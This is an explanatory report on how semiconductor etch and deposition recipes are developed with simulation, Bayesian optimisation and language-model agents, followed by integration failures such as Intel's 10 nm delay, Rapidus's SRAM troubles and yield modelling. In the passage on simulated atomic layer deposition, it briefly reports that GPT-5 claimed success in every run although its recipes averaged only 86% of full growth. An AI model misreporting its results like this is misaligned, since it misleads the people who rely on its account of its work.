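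Other researchers train neural networks to imitate a simulator. In *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated an etch of silicon dioxide under 918 combinations of pressure, power and gas flow, which took 331 hours of computing. They trained the network on 80% of the combinations and tested it on the rest, where it predicted the final shapes with a depth error of 1.6% and a wall-angle error of 1.4 degrees. It takes about 0.04 seconds per image, compared with about 22 minutes for a full simulation. However, it needs the first ten images of an etch to predict the next ten, so a user still has to obtain the first half another way. The errors are measured against the simulator, not against wafers, so the network would reproduce any mistake in the simulator. In a limited test on processed microscope images of real etches, its predictions had a similarity score of 0.93, where 1 means identical,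 compared with 0.99 on simulated images.

This approach can fail badly, as it has with electrical simulations. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (Wong, 2026) describes models trained on simulated diodes to infer properties such as layer thickness from electrical curves. They worked well on new simulated curves but gave absurd answers on measured ones, including layers metres thick. Adding noise to the training data, or reducing each curve to a few main features, brought the answers into a plausible range.

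Machine learning can also help calculate the forces between atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations give these forces accurately, but only for a few hundred atoms over a few trillionths of a second. A neural network trained on such calculations can handle many more atoms over much longer times. An and colleagues trained one network for silicon dioxide and one for silicon nitride, each on more than a million data points. The average error was 0.015 to 0.018 eV per atom in energy and about 0.3 eV per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) in force. The team used the networks to simulate 4,500 ion impacts on a patch 3 nm square. *Atomic-Scale Mechanisms of SiO2 Plasma-Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition Revealed by Molecular Dynamics* (2026) applies the same approach to deposition.

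A model of atomic forces can have a low average error and still simulate etching unrealistically. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) includes tests of 7net-0, a general-purpose network for atomic forces. Its errors were small in the simulated etches used for comparison. But when two atoms came closer than about 0.8 ångström, as happens in high-energy impacts, the calculated energy suddenly became negative, although atoms that close should repel each other strongly. To avoid this problem, An and colleagues used an established formula for very close collisions.

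An and colleagues' simulations reproduced several experimental results, including the rise in etch rate with ion energy, but were less accurate about how deep an etch goes before it stops. When CF⁺ ions at 300 eV hit silicon dioxide, the simulation removed more than 10 nm before a carbon film stopped the etch, while the experiment removed 2 nm. One likely reason is that the simulation let all gaseous products escape immediately, even from deep below the surface. When the researchers allowed only products within 2 nm of the surface to escape, the result came much closer to the experiment. But they chose this limit arbitrarily, and did not use it in their other simulations because there were too few measurements to fit a limit for each ion and energy.

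## Searching for a recipe with few wafers

Simulation rarely supplies an etch or deposition recipe, so engineers search for one by running trials. Each trial costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, tool time and electron microscope images, according to Kanarik and colleagues. Engineers typically test about a hundred recipes. An etch can have eleven settings, and testing every combination of just three values per setting would take 177,147 trials and cost at least $177 million. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, by Gottscho, puts the number of possible recipes at over 100 trillion.

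Engineers narrow the search with what they know about plasmas. If a hole tapers because too much carbon has built up on its walls, an engineer may add oxygen to remove the carbon. But oxygen also attacks the carbon-based mask, so the next trial may need a change in another setting. Correcting one measurement often spoils another, so the search is slow near the end, when every measurement has to be right at once.

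### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. A computer fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the result of every untested recipe and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. A rule called the acquisition function uses both numbers to pick the next recipe. After the trial, the computer refits the surrogate with the new result included. The acquisition function has to balance trials near the best recipe so far against trials where the surrogate is uncertain (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*).

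The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Suppose an engineer wants to reduce the error in a hole's width and, before any trial, expects an error of 50 nm, give or take 20 nm. One trial gives 30 nm. Let k be the correlation between the results of that recipe and of an untested one. It is close to 1 for nearly identical recipes and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. For the untested recipe, the Gaussian process gives

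predicted error = 50 + k(30 − 50)

uncertainty = 20√(1 − k²)

A common acquisition function, the lower confidence bound, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted error and picks the recipe with the lowest score. With a multiple of two, the scores are:

| k | Predicted error | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32 nm | 8.7 nm | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 40 nm | 17.3 nm | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 48 nm | 19.9 nm | 8.2 |

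The rule picks the recipe with k = 0.5, which has a worse predicted error than the closest recipe but a better chance of being very good. With a multiple of zero, the rule would always pick a recipe close to the best known result.

The same calculation works for eleven settings, but a few dozen trials then leave most recipes far from any tested one. For those recipes, the surrogate can only return the initial guess.

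### A contest on a virtual etch

Kanarik and colleagues, most of them at the equipment maker Lam Research, compared engineers with Bayesian optimisation in 2023. Kanarik told Alsop (2023), in *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, that the team originally planned to use real wafers. Gottscho, a co-author, suggested simulated ones, which let the team repeat the comparison hundreds of times on exactly the same process.

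The task was to etch a hole 200 nm wide in silicon dioxide by choosing the pressure, two powers, five gas flows, two pulse settings and the temperature. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reprints the six targets. The hole had to be 2,250 to 2,750 nm deep and 190 to 210 nm wide, both at the top and at its widest point. The widths at the top and bottom could differ by at most 15 nm. The etch rate had to be at least 100 nm per minute, and at least 350 nm of the 750 nm mask had to remain. Players paid $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch they submitted.

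Kanarik and colleagues estimated from a sample of 35,000 that a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all six targets. The estimate is rough because only about one recipe in the sample met them.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience and three junior ones with less than one. They changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices and submitted four recipes per batch on average. All of them improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet the last targets at the same time. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in 21 batches at four recipes per batch.

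The researchers ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each. Every run began with 32 recipes spread at random over the whole range of settings, and the algorithm then chose one recipe at a time. The best version, which used a Gaussian process and the lower confidence bound, met the target for less than the engineer's $105,000 in 11% of its runs. The other two did so in 2% and in less than 1%. Altogether, 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. The researchers stopped the rest at $105,000, except for one they let continue until it met the target at $739,000.

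### When the engineer hands over

The team then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to the handover point and a narrower range for each setting. With the earliest of five handover points, the three algorithms beat the engineer's own total of $105,000 in 20%, 43% and 42% of runs, so the median run still cost more than the engineer working alone. With the third, the best algorithm's median cost was $52,000, including what the engineer had already spent. The total rose again with later handovers.

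The total cost therefore forms a V when plotted against the amount of data from the engineer. On the left side, each extra dollar the engineer spends cuts the algorithm's cost by more than a dollar, because the results narrow its search. On the right side, the algorithm already has enough data to guide its search, and the engineer's further trials cost more than they save. Engineers make slow progress there by changing one or two settings at a time, while the algorithm can adjust all eleven together.

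Much of the help came from the narrower ranges, which raised a random recipe's chance of working from 0.003% to 0.27%. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that picking recipes at random within those ranges would beat the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did when searching the full ranges.

The $52,000 figure is somewhat favourable because it comes from the best of three algorithms at the best of five handover points, which the researchers identified only after running them all. Savings also varied with the engineer who started, although one junior engineer's data helped the algorithm as much as a senior engineer's. Kanarik told Alsop that the handover point doesn't have to be exact, because a fairly wide range of points saved money.

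Halving the cost also doesn't necessarily halve the time, although Kanarik suggested in the interview that it roughly might. If the engineer ran four batches of four recipes and the algorithm then ran 16 recipes one at a time, the cost would be $52,000. But that is 20 batches, almost as many as the engineer's 21, and in a laboratory each batch adds a wait for etching and microscopy. Algorithms that propose several recipes at once can shorten the total wait.

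The search was also easier in simulation than it would be in a factory. Repeated simulations of a recipe varied by only about 2 nm, and the virtual chamber never drifted. On a real tool, an engineer may have to repeat a recipe to tell whether a small improvement is real. Players also had to get only one hole right, while a production recipe must work across the whole wafer. The researchers adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the trends in real etches, but Gottscho describes it as "not precisely predictive". The contest is therefore good evidence that engineers and algorithms are strong at different stages, but weaker evidence of how much money a real project would save. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already using the approach on real processes with good results, but gave no figures.

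### Searches on real wafers

In 2025, Leeftink and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation on production wafers, using it to tune a laser that cuts them into dies. The process had eleven settings across three laser passes. The search took 174 iterations, four wafers and about three weeks, while an engineer usually needs two or three wafers and two to four weeks. The search saved little time, but a technician could run it.

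Starting from a standard recipe, an engineer reached 3.01 wafers per hour. The best acceptable recipe the algorithm tested was slower, at 2.81. Another recipe, chosen using the final surrogate, reached 3.25, and one round of changes by an engineer raised that to 4.03 with similar die strength. The algorithm went first and the engineer last, the reverse of the order that worked in the virtual etch. One likely reason this order worked is that many test cuts fit on one wafer, so the algorithm could search broadly without using many wafers. It also started with information from an earlier search on bare silicon.

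Automation can speed up the trials themselves. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automatic system for depositing gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The system deposits a film, measures how it absorbs light and calculates its Urbach energy, a measure of disorder in the material. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow for the next film. People still load the wafers, up to five at a time, and carry each film to the optical instrument.

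The system reached an Urbach energy of 182 meV on its 56th run, compared with 280 meV for the best previously reported sputtered film. The researchers inferred from the data that the four settings act almost independently, except for an interaction between temperature and oxygen. A person then used this finding to tune the settings by hand, first one at a time and then temperature and oxygen together. They matched the automatic system's result after 65 runs and reached 163 meV after 85.

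The difference in working days was larger. The automatic system took about 8, and manual work would have taken an estimated 22. Most of the saving came from doing seven or eight runs a day instead of three. The comparison probably understates the benefit of automation, since the person had a rule derived from the automatic system's data. But growing a single film and measuring it optically is much quicker than etching a patterned wafer and cutting it open to examine under a microscope, so a chip factory may not get the same speed-up.

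### Giving the algorithm prior knowledge

The algorithms in the virtual etch began without any knowledge of plasmas. One way to supply some is to build known trends into the surrogate. Hu, Li and colleagues, in *Physics-Informed Bayesian Optimization Framework for Etching Rate and Surface Roughness Co-optimization*, assumed that the etch rate rises with pressure times power and that roughness rises with pressure divided by power. A Gaussian process then learned only the deviations from these trends. None of the first eight simulated trials met the targets, but the method then proposed a ninth that did, with settings outside the range already tested. This problem was much easier than the virtual etch because it had only two settings and two targets.

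Gu and colleagues instead trained one neural network in advance to imitate the etching machine and a second to work backwards from the desired result to the settings. They report meeting Kanarik's six targets in five iterations, against at least 20 for the combined approach and 84 for a senior engineer. These counts are not comparable, because Gu and colleagues used artificial data and their own simulated machine, and the five iterations leave out the data needed to train the first network. Collecting those data on a real tool would use up wafers.

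Language models can draw on published experience. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) describes a search for ways to make a material. A language model summarised the literature and used it to choose the first trials. For the same number of samples, Bayesian optimisation found better compromises between the search's goals when it started from these trials than when it started from evenly spread ones.

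*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 ran the whole search on a simulated atomic layer deposition tool. The models had to find the shortest pulses of two gases that still gave nearly full growth. They usually averaged 15 trials or fewer, about as many as human experts use in published work. In a test with o3, a hint about the process, such as the expected growth per cycle, cut the average from 21 trials to between 13 and 16.

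The recipes varied widely from run to run. When GPT-5 started from very short pulses on a slow process, its final recipes gave only 86% of full growth on average, although it reported success in every run. The models also had trouble noticing when growth did not level off at all. o3 detected this in three to six runs out of ten, depending on the strength of the effect. Most of the runs that missed it had not tried long enough pulses. Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, likewise found that what an agent discovered in a simulated reactor depended on the path it took.

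Newer models have overtaken o3 and GPT-5, so these results probably understate what language models can do now. Earlier generations quickly got better at choosing the right chemicals. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reports that scores on 30 such tasks rose from 0.39 for GPT-3.5 to 0.96 for o3, where 1 is perfect. Models did worse on processes that the literature rarely covers, which matters for new chip processes because companies keep the details secret. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) warns that language models also propose steps that the available tools can't perform or settings outside the process window, and recommends checking their proposals with a separate program.

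A language model can get feedback without using a wafer when software can evaluate its proposals. In *VPEvolve* (2026), an agent edits the rules for correcting lithography masks and receives the results from a commercial correction tool. For most etches, this feedback still requires a trial on a wafer.

### Why some trials would remain

A model that matched the best engineer's knowledge could take over the early stage of the virtual etch. The search would still cost about $52,000, because the wafers cost the same whether an engineer or a model chooses the recipe. At the contest's prices, that pays for 26 recipes run singly or about 41 in batches of four. To cost less, the search would need better early choices than the engineer's or fewer trials near the target.

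Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will always need new data near the target, because the settings interact most strongly there and small errors matter. In the interview with Alsop, Kanarik said that even a complete record of past processes might include little data from that small region. Each new process has different layers or runs on a different tool, and the same recipe run three years apart would probably give different results because of variables that nobody records.

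This is a good reason to expect that some trials will still be needed, but it doesn't show how many. If an unrecorded difference between two chambers shifts a hole's width by 15 nm, a recipe aimed at exactly 200 nm will miss the 190 to 210 nm target on its first trial, however much the model has learned from other tools. If the shift is steady and the model accurately predicts how each setting affects the width, a few measurements may be enough to correct for it.

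## Joining the steps: failures that appear only in the full process

Engineers usually develop the recipe for a process step on test wafers that carry only the films that step needs. On a product wafer, the same step has hundreds of others before it and hundreds more after it. Integration is the work of making all the steps succeed in sequence on one wafer. New processes often fall behind schedule at this stage because some failures appear only when the steps are combined.

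### How good steps spoil one another

Heat is a common cause of these failures. Briefly heating the wafer to about 1,000 °C repairs the silicon after implantation, but the same heat would ruin copper wires. Factories therefore build the wires later and keep every step after that below about 400 °C. Each hot step also reheats the layers already on the wafer, so implanted atoms spread, films crystallise and neighbouring materials react.

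Chemicals can reach places they should not. A gas that etches one film may attack another through a hole that an earlier step opened. A film can also absorb a chemical and release it several steps later. Metal atoms from one wafer can stick to a tool and contaminate the next wafer.

Mechanical stress builds up because materials shrink by different amounts as the wafer cools. If two bonded materials expand by α₁ and α₂ per degree, a temperature change ΔT produces a mismatch of

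strain = (α₁ − α₂) × ΔT

Enough strain bows the wafer, peels films or cracks wires.

Small errors in separate steps also add up. Suppose a contact fails if it lands more than 10.5 nm from its target, and its position varies on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 nm. The limit is seven standard deviations away, so a chip with a billion contacts has 0.003 bad ones on average. If two more steps each add an independent error of the same size, the combined standard deviation is 1.5 × √3, or 2.6 nm. The limit is then about four standard deviations away, so the same chip has about 53,000 bad contacts, although each of the three steps looks excellent when measured alone.

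### Copper wires and fragile insulators

The delay of a signal along a wire is roughly proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage). In the 1990s chipmakers used aluminium wires separated by silicon dioxide. Copper's resistivity is about 37% lower than aluminium's. The capacitance depends on the insulator's k value, which is about 4 for silicon dioxide and was expected to be 2.7 or less for new low-k materials. Switching to both copper and a low-k insulator would cut the delay by more than half (0.63 × 0.68 = 0.43).

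Engineers knew the main problems with copper beforehand. It moves easily through silicon dioxide into the silicon, where it ruins transistors, and it forms no compounds that evaporate at normal etching temperatures, so a plasma can't easily carve it into wires. IBM instead etched trenches into the insulator, lined them with a barrier metal, filled them with copper and polished off the excess. Factories also kept copper wafers away from the tools that make transistors. In 1997, IBM presented a full copper process at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the main conference on transistors, and it shipped processors made with it the next year.

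The insulators took much longer. The US industry's 1997 roadmap projected k values of 2 or below by about 2003, but leading factories were then using materials with k values of about 3 to 3.6. Chipmakers lower k by adding carbon or pores, which also makes the material weaker and easier to damage.

In 2000, IBM chose SiLK, a polymer from Dow Chemical, as the insulator for its 130 nm process. SiLK expands by about 60 parts per million per °C, and copper by 17. Between room temperature and 400 °C, the polymer expands about 1.6% more than the copper, or 8 nm over the height of a 500 nm via, a vertical connection between two wire layers. It therefore pulled on the vias whenever the wafer or finished chip warmed up. IBM engineers reported in 2004 that repeated temperature swings cracked stacks of vias in this kind of insulator. IBM abandoned SiLK for mainstream production and moved to a carbon-doped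 oxide at 90 nm.

The oxygen plasma that strips the resist also removes carbon from carbon-doped oxide insulators, which then absorb water. Water has a k of about 80, so an insulator with a k of 2.7 that contains 2% water by volume would have a k of 4.2, worse than the silicon dioxide it replaced. This estimate is a simple average by volume and probably overstates the effect. Factories switched to gentler plasmas, often based on hydrogen.

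Lithography had problems too. Some of the films around the wires contained nitrogen and released small amounts of ammonia-like compounds, which rose through open vias into the resist of the next layer. There they neutralised the acid that the resist produces where light strikes it, so the developer left plugs of resist where trenches should have opened. Neither the film nor the resist was faulty on its own. Engineers changed the films, added barriers and chose less sensitive resists.

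Polishing could peel the soft low-k insulating layers off the wafer. Factories lowered the polishing pressure, and designers filled empty areas with unused copper shapes so that the surface wore down evenly. Copper wiring came into use roughly on schedule, but low-k insulators ran several years behind the roadmap. In the meantime, companies kept shipping chips by using a denser insulator and accepting slower wires.

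### Metal gates and the heat problem

A transistor's gate controls the current beneath it through a thin insulator. A thinner insulator gives stronger control, but by the 90 nm generation Intel's silicon dioxide was only 1.2 nm thick, about five atoms, and electrons leaked straight through. A material with a higher k gives the same control at a greater thickness. Engineers compare materials by the equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide:

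equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9 / k

A 3 nm film of hafnium oxide with a dielectric constant of 20 has about the same capacitance as 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide but leaks far less current.

Researchers first tried replacing only the insulator and keeping the usual gate of polysilicon, a form of silicon made of many small crystals. The transistors then needed too high a voltage to switch on, and current flowed poorly through them. A metal gate largely fixed these problems, but the two types of transistor on a chip need metals with different electrical properties. The hot step after gate formation in the traditional sequence also shifted the switching voltage and could grow new silicon dioxide under the hafnium oxide. An extra 0.4 nm of silicon dioxide raises the equivalent thickness from 0.6 to 1.0 nm, which removes much of the benefit of the new insulator.

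Intel solved the problem by changing the order of the steps. The factory builds a temporary polysilicon gate, completes the hot steps, covers the wafer with insulator and polishes it until the tops of the gates are exposed. It then etches out the polysilicon, fills the space with metal and polishes again. The metal avoids the highest temperatures, but the polishing has to stop at almost the same height on every gate.

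The change caused Intel no notable delay. Its first 45 nm processors went on sale in November 2007, about two years after the first 65 nm ones. Intel had announced a working 153-megabit memory on the process in January 2006, so it had almost two years to find faults before products shipped. At the 2007 IEDM, Intel reported that gate leakage had fallen more than 25-fold in one type of transistor and 1,000-fold in the other.

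IBM and its partners kept the traditional order for their 32 nm generation and corrected the voltages with thin layers of other materials. This needed fewer new steps and restricted designers less. In September 2011 AMD lowered its revenue forecast because of yield and manufacturing problems in the 32 nm process at GlobalFoundries, one of those partners. Earlier that year, the IBM group had announced it would adopt Intel's order at 20 nm. The gate is therefore a plausible cause of the yield problems, but the companies never confirmed this.

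### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel expected 10 nm processors around 2016. It moved the date to the second half of 2017, shipped a small number of chips with their graphics switched off in 2018, and reached volume production in 2019, about three years late.

A new node typically doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre, but Intel aimed for 2.7 times as many. EUV machines were not ready for production, so Intel had to print the patterns with 193 nm light. One exposure at that wavelength can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, centre to centre, and Intel wanted 36 nm for its finest wires.

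To make finer lines, a factory prints widely spaced ones, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The remaining coatings form twice as many lines, and a second round doubles them again. An error in the first coating's thickness therefore shifts the lines formed from it. The factory then uses more masks to cut the lines into separate wires, and each mask has to align with the pattern below.

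Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors in April 2018 that some features needed five or six patterning passes and that the extra passes produced more defects. If each pass leaves 99.5% of dies undamaged, ten layers with one pass each give a yield of 95%, while ten layers with six passes each give 74%. If each pass leaves only 98% undamaged, the yields fall to 82% and 30%. An increase in loss per pass that a simple process can tolerate can therefore make a heavily patterned one commercially unviable.

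Intel also introduced cobalt in its two lowest wire layers. Copper needs a barrier on each side of the wire, so an 18 nm wire with 3 nm barriers has room for only 12 nm of copper. Cobalt has a higher resistivity but can use a thinner barrier, and strong currents displace its atoms less easily. At IEDM in 2017, Intel reported that cobalt lasted five to ten times as long under such currents and halved the resistance of vias.

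Analysts have blamed the delay on the cobalt and on a new layout that places contacts directly above the active part of the gate, where a small etching error can cause a short circuit. Intel never published a breakdown of its yield loss, so how much each change contributed remains disputed. In its later Intel 4 process, the company returned to copper for the lowest wires, with a cobalt coating. The return to copper is consistent with the suspicion about cobalt, but Intel may equally have wanted copper's lower resistance.

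Krzanich's successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that Intel had set too aggressive a target when scaling was becoming harder. Intel kept revising the 10 nm process while selling improved versions of its 14 nm one. However, it had designed its new processor cores for 10 nm, and it didn't sell a version redesigned for 14 nm until 2021. Intel's plan for its 7 nm process, later renamed Intel 4, was more cautious: it would double density and use EUV. Even so, the company announced in July 2020 that yield was a year behind its target because of a newly identified defect.

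### Gate-all-around transistors and power from the back

The gate-all-around nanosheet transistors in TSMC's N2 process switch off current more completely than transistors with a gate on three sides of a fin. To make them, the factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into narrow stacks and later etches away the silicon-germanium. It then has to coat every side of the remaining sheets with insulator and metal, through gaps of around 10 nm. Heat before the etch can mix germanium into the silicon and blur the boundary where the etch should stop. Any residue between the sheets blocks the gate, and the most common inspection tools can hardly detect it because they view the wafer from above.

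Backside power delivery moves the power wires beneath the transistors. In older chips, power enters at the top and passes down through a dozen or more layers of wiring that also carry signals. Moving the power wires shortens the path, reduces voltage loss and leaves more room for signal wires. The factory first builds the transistors and signal wires as usual. It then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, removes nearly all the original silicon, makes contacts from behind and adds the power wires.

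Small distortions become a serious problem in this sequence. If bonding stretches a 300 mm wafer by one part in a million, points at its edge move by 150 nm, while the new contacts must line up with the transistors to within a few nanometres. Lithography machines can correct a smooth stretch but not an irregular one. The front wires also limit the temperature of every later step. Engineers traditionally find faults by looking through the back of the chip with infrared light, but the power wires now block that light.

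Before combining backside power with new transistors, Intel tested it on a chip called Blue Sky Creek, which used the fin-shaped transistors of the Intel 4 process. In 2023 the company reported 6% higher clock speeds, over 30% less voltage loss and defect levels close to those of ordinary Intel 4. It also had to develop new ways to find faults and remove heat. The experiment showed that backside power could work on complete processors, but not how it would interact with the stacked sheets of a gate-all-around transistor.

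Intel's 2021 roadmap put both changes into a process called 20A, due in 2024. In September 2024 the company cancelled its 20A products to concentrate on the next process, 18A. The first products with both changes were PC chips made on 18A. They came out in early 2026, more than a year later than planned, while yield was still rising month by month. Intel has not said how much of the delay came from the transistors, the backside wiring or the combination.

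TSMC introduced gate-all-around transistors in its N2 process but left backside power delivery to a later process, A16. N2 entered production on schedule. Samsung was the first to announce production of gate-all-around transistors, in June 2022, also without backside power. Press reports described very low early yields, which Samsung did not confirm.

### Rapidus: working transistors but no reported working memory

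Rapidus is making this transition with a process licensed from IBM, which sold its chip factories in 2015 and never took the process into volume production. Rapidus announced its first 2 nm prototype in July 2025. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

In an April 2026 press release, Rapidus (2026) reported that it had met its goals for the year and would next work on yield and the accuracy of its prototypes. *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (METI, 2026), a progress report by Japan's industry ministry, described the 2 nm research as on its original schedule. After a review by outside experts, the government approved a further ¥631.5 billion for the company's technology development in fiscal 2026 (METI, 2026).

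*日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界, cites a November Bloomberg report that Rapidus had not yet made a working cell of SRAM, the memory in processor caches. *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), from 东方财富网, gives more detail from unnamed people familiar with the project. They said Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least several months behind. It had also struggled to control dust and particles in its cleanroom. They thought the process might succeed after a delay of several years.

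Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028. It called its research details confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). 东方财富网 adds that the company cited a panel of outside experts who had found in September that development was progressing. Rapidus thus answered the question about the schedule but not the one about SRAM. FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026), a Japanese magazine report, says that the news agency Jiji had separately reported yield problems and a delay to fiscal 2028. The ministry denied both Bloomberg's report and Jiji's.

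A working memory is much stronger evidence that the full process works than a working transistor is. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four hold the stored value by keeping each other switched on or off, and two connect the cell to the circuits that read and write it. The cell must keep its value when it is read but change when it is written. If the transistors are poorly matched, one of these operations fails.

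For example, suppose a cell fails when the mismatch between its transistors exceeds 150 millivolts. If the standard deviation is 25 millivolts, the limit is six standard deviations away, and a 256-megabit memory has about 0.5 bad cells. If it is 30 millivolts, the memory has about 150 bad cells. An engineer who measured a few hundred transistors might not notice this 20% increase in variation, which multiplies the failures almost 300 times.

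Neither mismatch nor dust easily explains a complete lack of working cells. With this much variation, nearly all individual cells would still work, and dust would spare many of them too. Even at ten killing defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a 10 mm² memory with no spare rows a yield of 37%. If Rapidus had no working cell, a systematic fault is more likely, such as a missing connection or a transistor type that doesn't perform as designed. If the sources meant that no complete memory worked, variation alone could explain the failure. It is unclear from the published accounts which they meant, and Rapidus has not named a cause. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) links the trouble to the use of EUV in making gate-all-around transistors.

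In December the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Rapidus would delay its most advanced products. According to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), standard chips for uses such as cars and robots would still start in the second half of fiscal 2027, but full production of chips for AI data centres would wait until fiscal 2028 or later. The standard design kit could arrive in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028. A company executive attributed the change to growing customer demands. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that work to improve the memory cells was clearly behind and that problems with stable mass production remained.

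"Behind on improvement" is milder than "no working cells". Rapidus may have made progress between the two reports, or the reports' sources may have described the same situation differently. Either way, Rapidus appears to be well behind where TSMC was at a similar stage. TSMC's N2 test memory already yielded over 80% a year and a half before production, while Rapidus was 11 to 16 months from its production date when the SRAM report appeared.

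The licence gave Rapidus a working design and a sequence of steps, but Rapidus still had to reproduce IBM's results with its own tools. Some steps probably differ from IBM's, since Rapidus processes wafers one at a time throughout.

### What better models could have foreseen

Some of these failures were predictable from basic physics. Engineers can calculate the strain between copper and SiLK in one line, and stress software could have shown which vias would bear the most load. Software can also estimate how bonding will stretch a wafer. Predicting which via will crack is much harder, because that depends on how well the metal sticks at the bottom of each hole, which depends on the preceding etch and clean. So engineers would still have needed test structures to decide whether the material was usable.

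Engineers can predict other failures only if they think of the mechanism first. A lithography model that leaves out nitrogen compounds in the insulator can't predict that they will spoil the resist, however fast the computer. A process with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers can't simulate them all in detail, and most are harmless. A language model with access to the scientific literature and a company's records could help by listing the pairs most likely to interact, since many of the underlying reactions are already known. Some of the pairs it listed would be false alarms, and the factory would have to test the serious candidates on wafers.

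Researchers could have learned from calculations of atomic structure that hafnium oxide loses oxygen when heated, which shifts the switching voltage of the gate above it. The size of the shift depends on properties of the real film, such as its impurities, and on the gases around it during heating. With a good model, researchers could probably have dropped weak options earlier, but they would still have needed to test complete gates.

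Intel's 10 nm delay had less to do with misunderstanding the physics than with uncertainty about how quickly the company could reduce the loss of dies at each patterning pass. It was easy to calculate that more passes would lose more dies, but simulating the intended pattern couldn't predict how quickly that loss would fall. Better forecasts might have led managers to choose a lower density or prepare designs for 14 nm sooner.

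### Limiting the damage

Making one large change at a time leaves fewer possible causes when something fails. TSMC largely kept the wiring of its 20 nm process when it introduced fin-shaped transistors at 16 nm, and Intel kept its existing type of lithography when it introduced metal gates at 45 nm. But some changes must be made together, as with the metal gates and their new insulator, and a company that separates changes may have to wait another generation for the benefit of the second. Intel avoided part of that wait by testing backside power with an old transistor in a parallel project, which required extra engineers and wafers.

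A test vehicle is a chip that a company builds to expose faults rather than to sell. It is most useful when it contains the structures that products will need. A large SRAM reveals mismatched transistors and rare defects, and engineers can locate each failure because the cells form a regular grid. It is less useful for finding problems with long wires, heat and unusual layouts, so test wafers usually also carry processor circuits and special wiring patterns.

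Fallbacks protect the schedule when testing finds a problem that nobody can fix quickly. They work best if the company keeps the old option ready and customers' designs can use it. These transitions support all three precautions. But there are only a few cases, and the companies also differed in experience and money, so the cases don't show how much delay any one precaution would have prevented.

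Rapidus has little room for these failures. Its transistor, factory and EUV tools are all new to it, and it has no older process to sell. Tom's Hardware notes that all its production is at a single site. Its nearest thing to a fallback is starting with the standard chips. TSMC also begins with easier products, according to 环球网. Starting this way gives Rapidus more time for its high-performance designs, but chips for cars and robots need working SRAM too.

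## Sorting yield loss and tracing its causes

When many dies on a finished wafer fail, engineers divide the loss into random and systematic loss. Random loss comes from chance defects, such as a particle landing across two wires. Systematic loss has a repeatable cause in the layout, the process or a tool. For example, a film may be too thin near the edge of every wafer, or a narrow gap in the layout may close whenever the exposure is slightly too strong. *Addressable array technology for systematic yield monitoring at 65nm*, in Semiconductor Digest, attributes systematic loss to features whose process window is too small for the factory's normal variation.

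Random and systematic loss need different remedies. To reduce random loss, a factory has to become cleaner, with purer chemicals, better filters and more frequent chamber cleaning. Each improvement usually removes a little of the loss. To reduce systematic loss, engineers have to find the cause and change a recipe, correct a mask or repair a tool. One such change can recover the whole loss, but cleaning won't correct a systematic fault such as a gap that is too narrow. According to *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman's (2014) course notes from Berkeley, factories typically make faster progress on systematic loss because it leaves patterns that engineers can follow.

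### Splitting the loss with pairs of dies

The simplest model multiplies the Poisson yield by a second factor:

Y = Ys·exp(−A·D0)

Ys is the fraction of dies that escape systematic loss. A single yield figure can't determine both Ys and D0, but engineers can get a second figure from the same wafer by grouping neighbouring dies into pairs. They treat each pair as one die of twice the area and count it as working only if both dies work. If r = exp(−A·D0), single dies yield Ys·r and pairs yield Ys·r².

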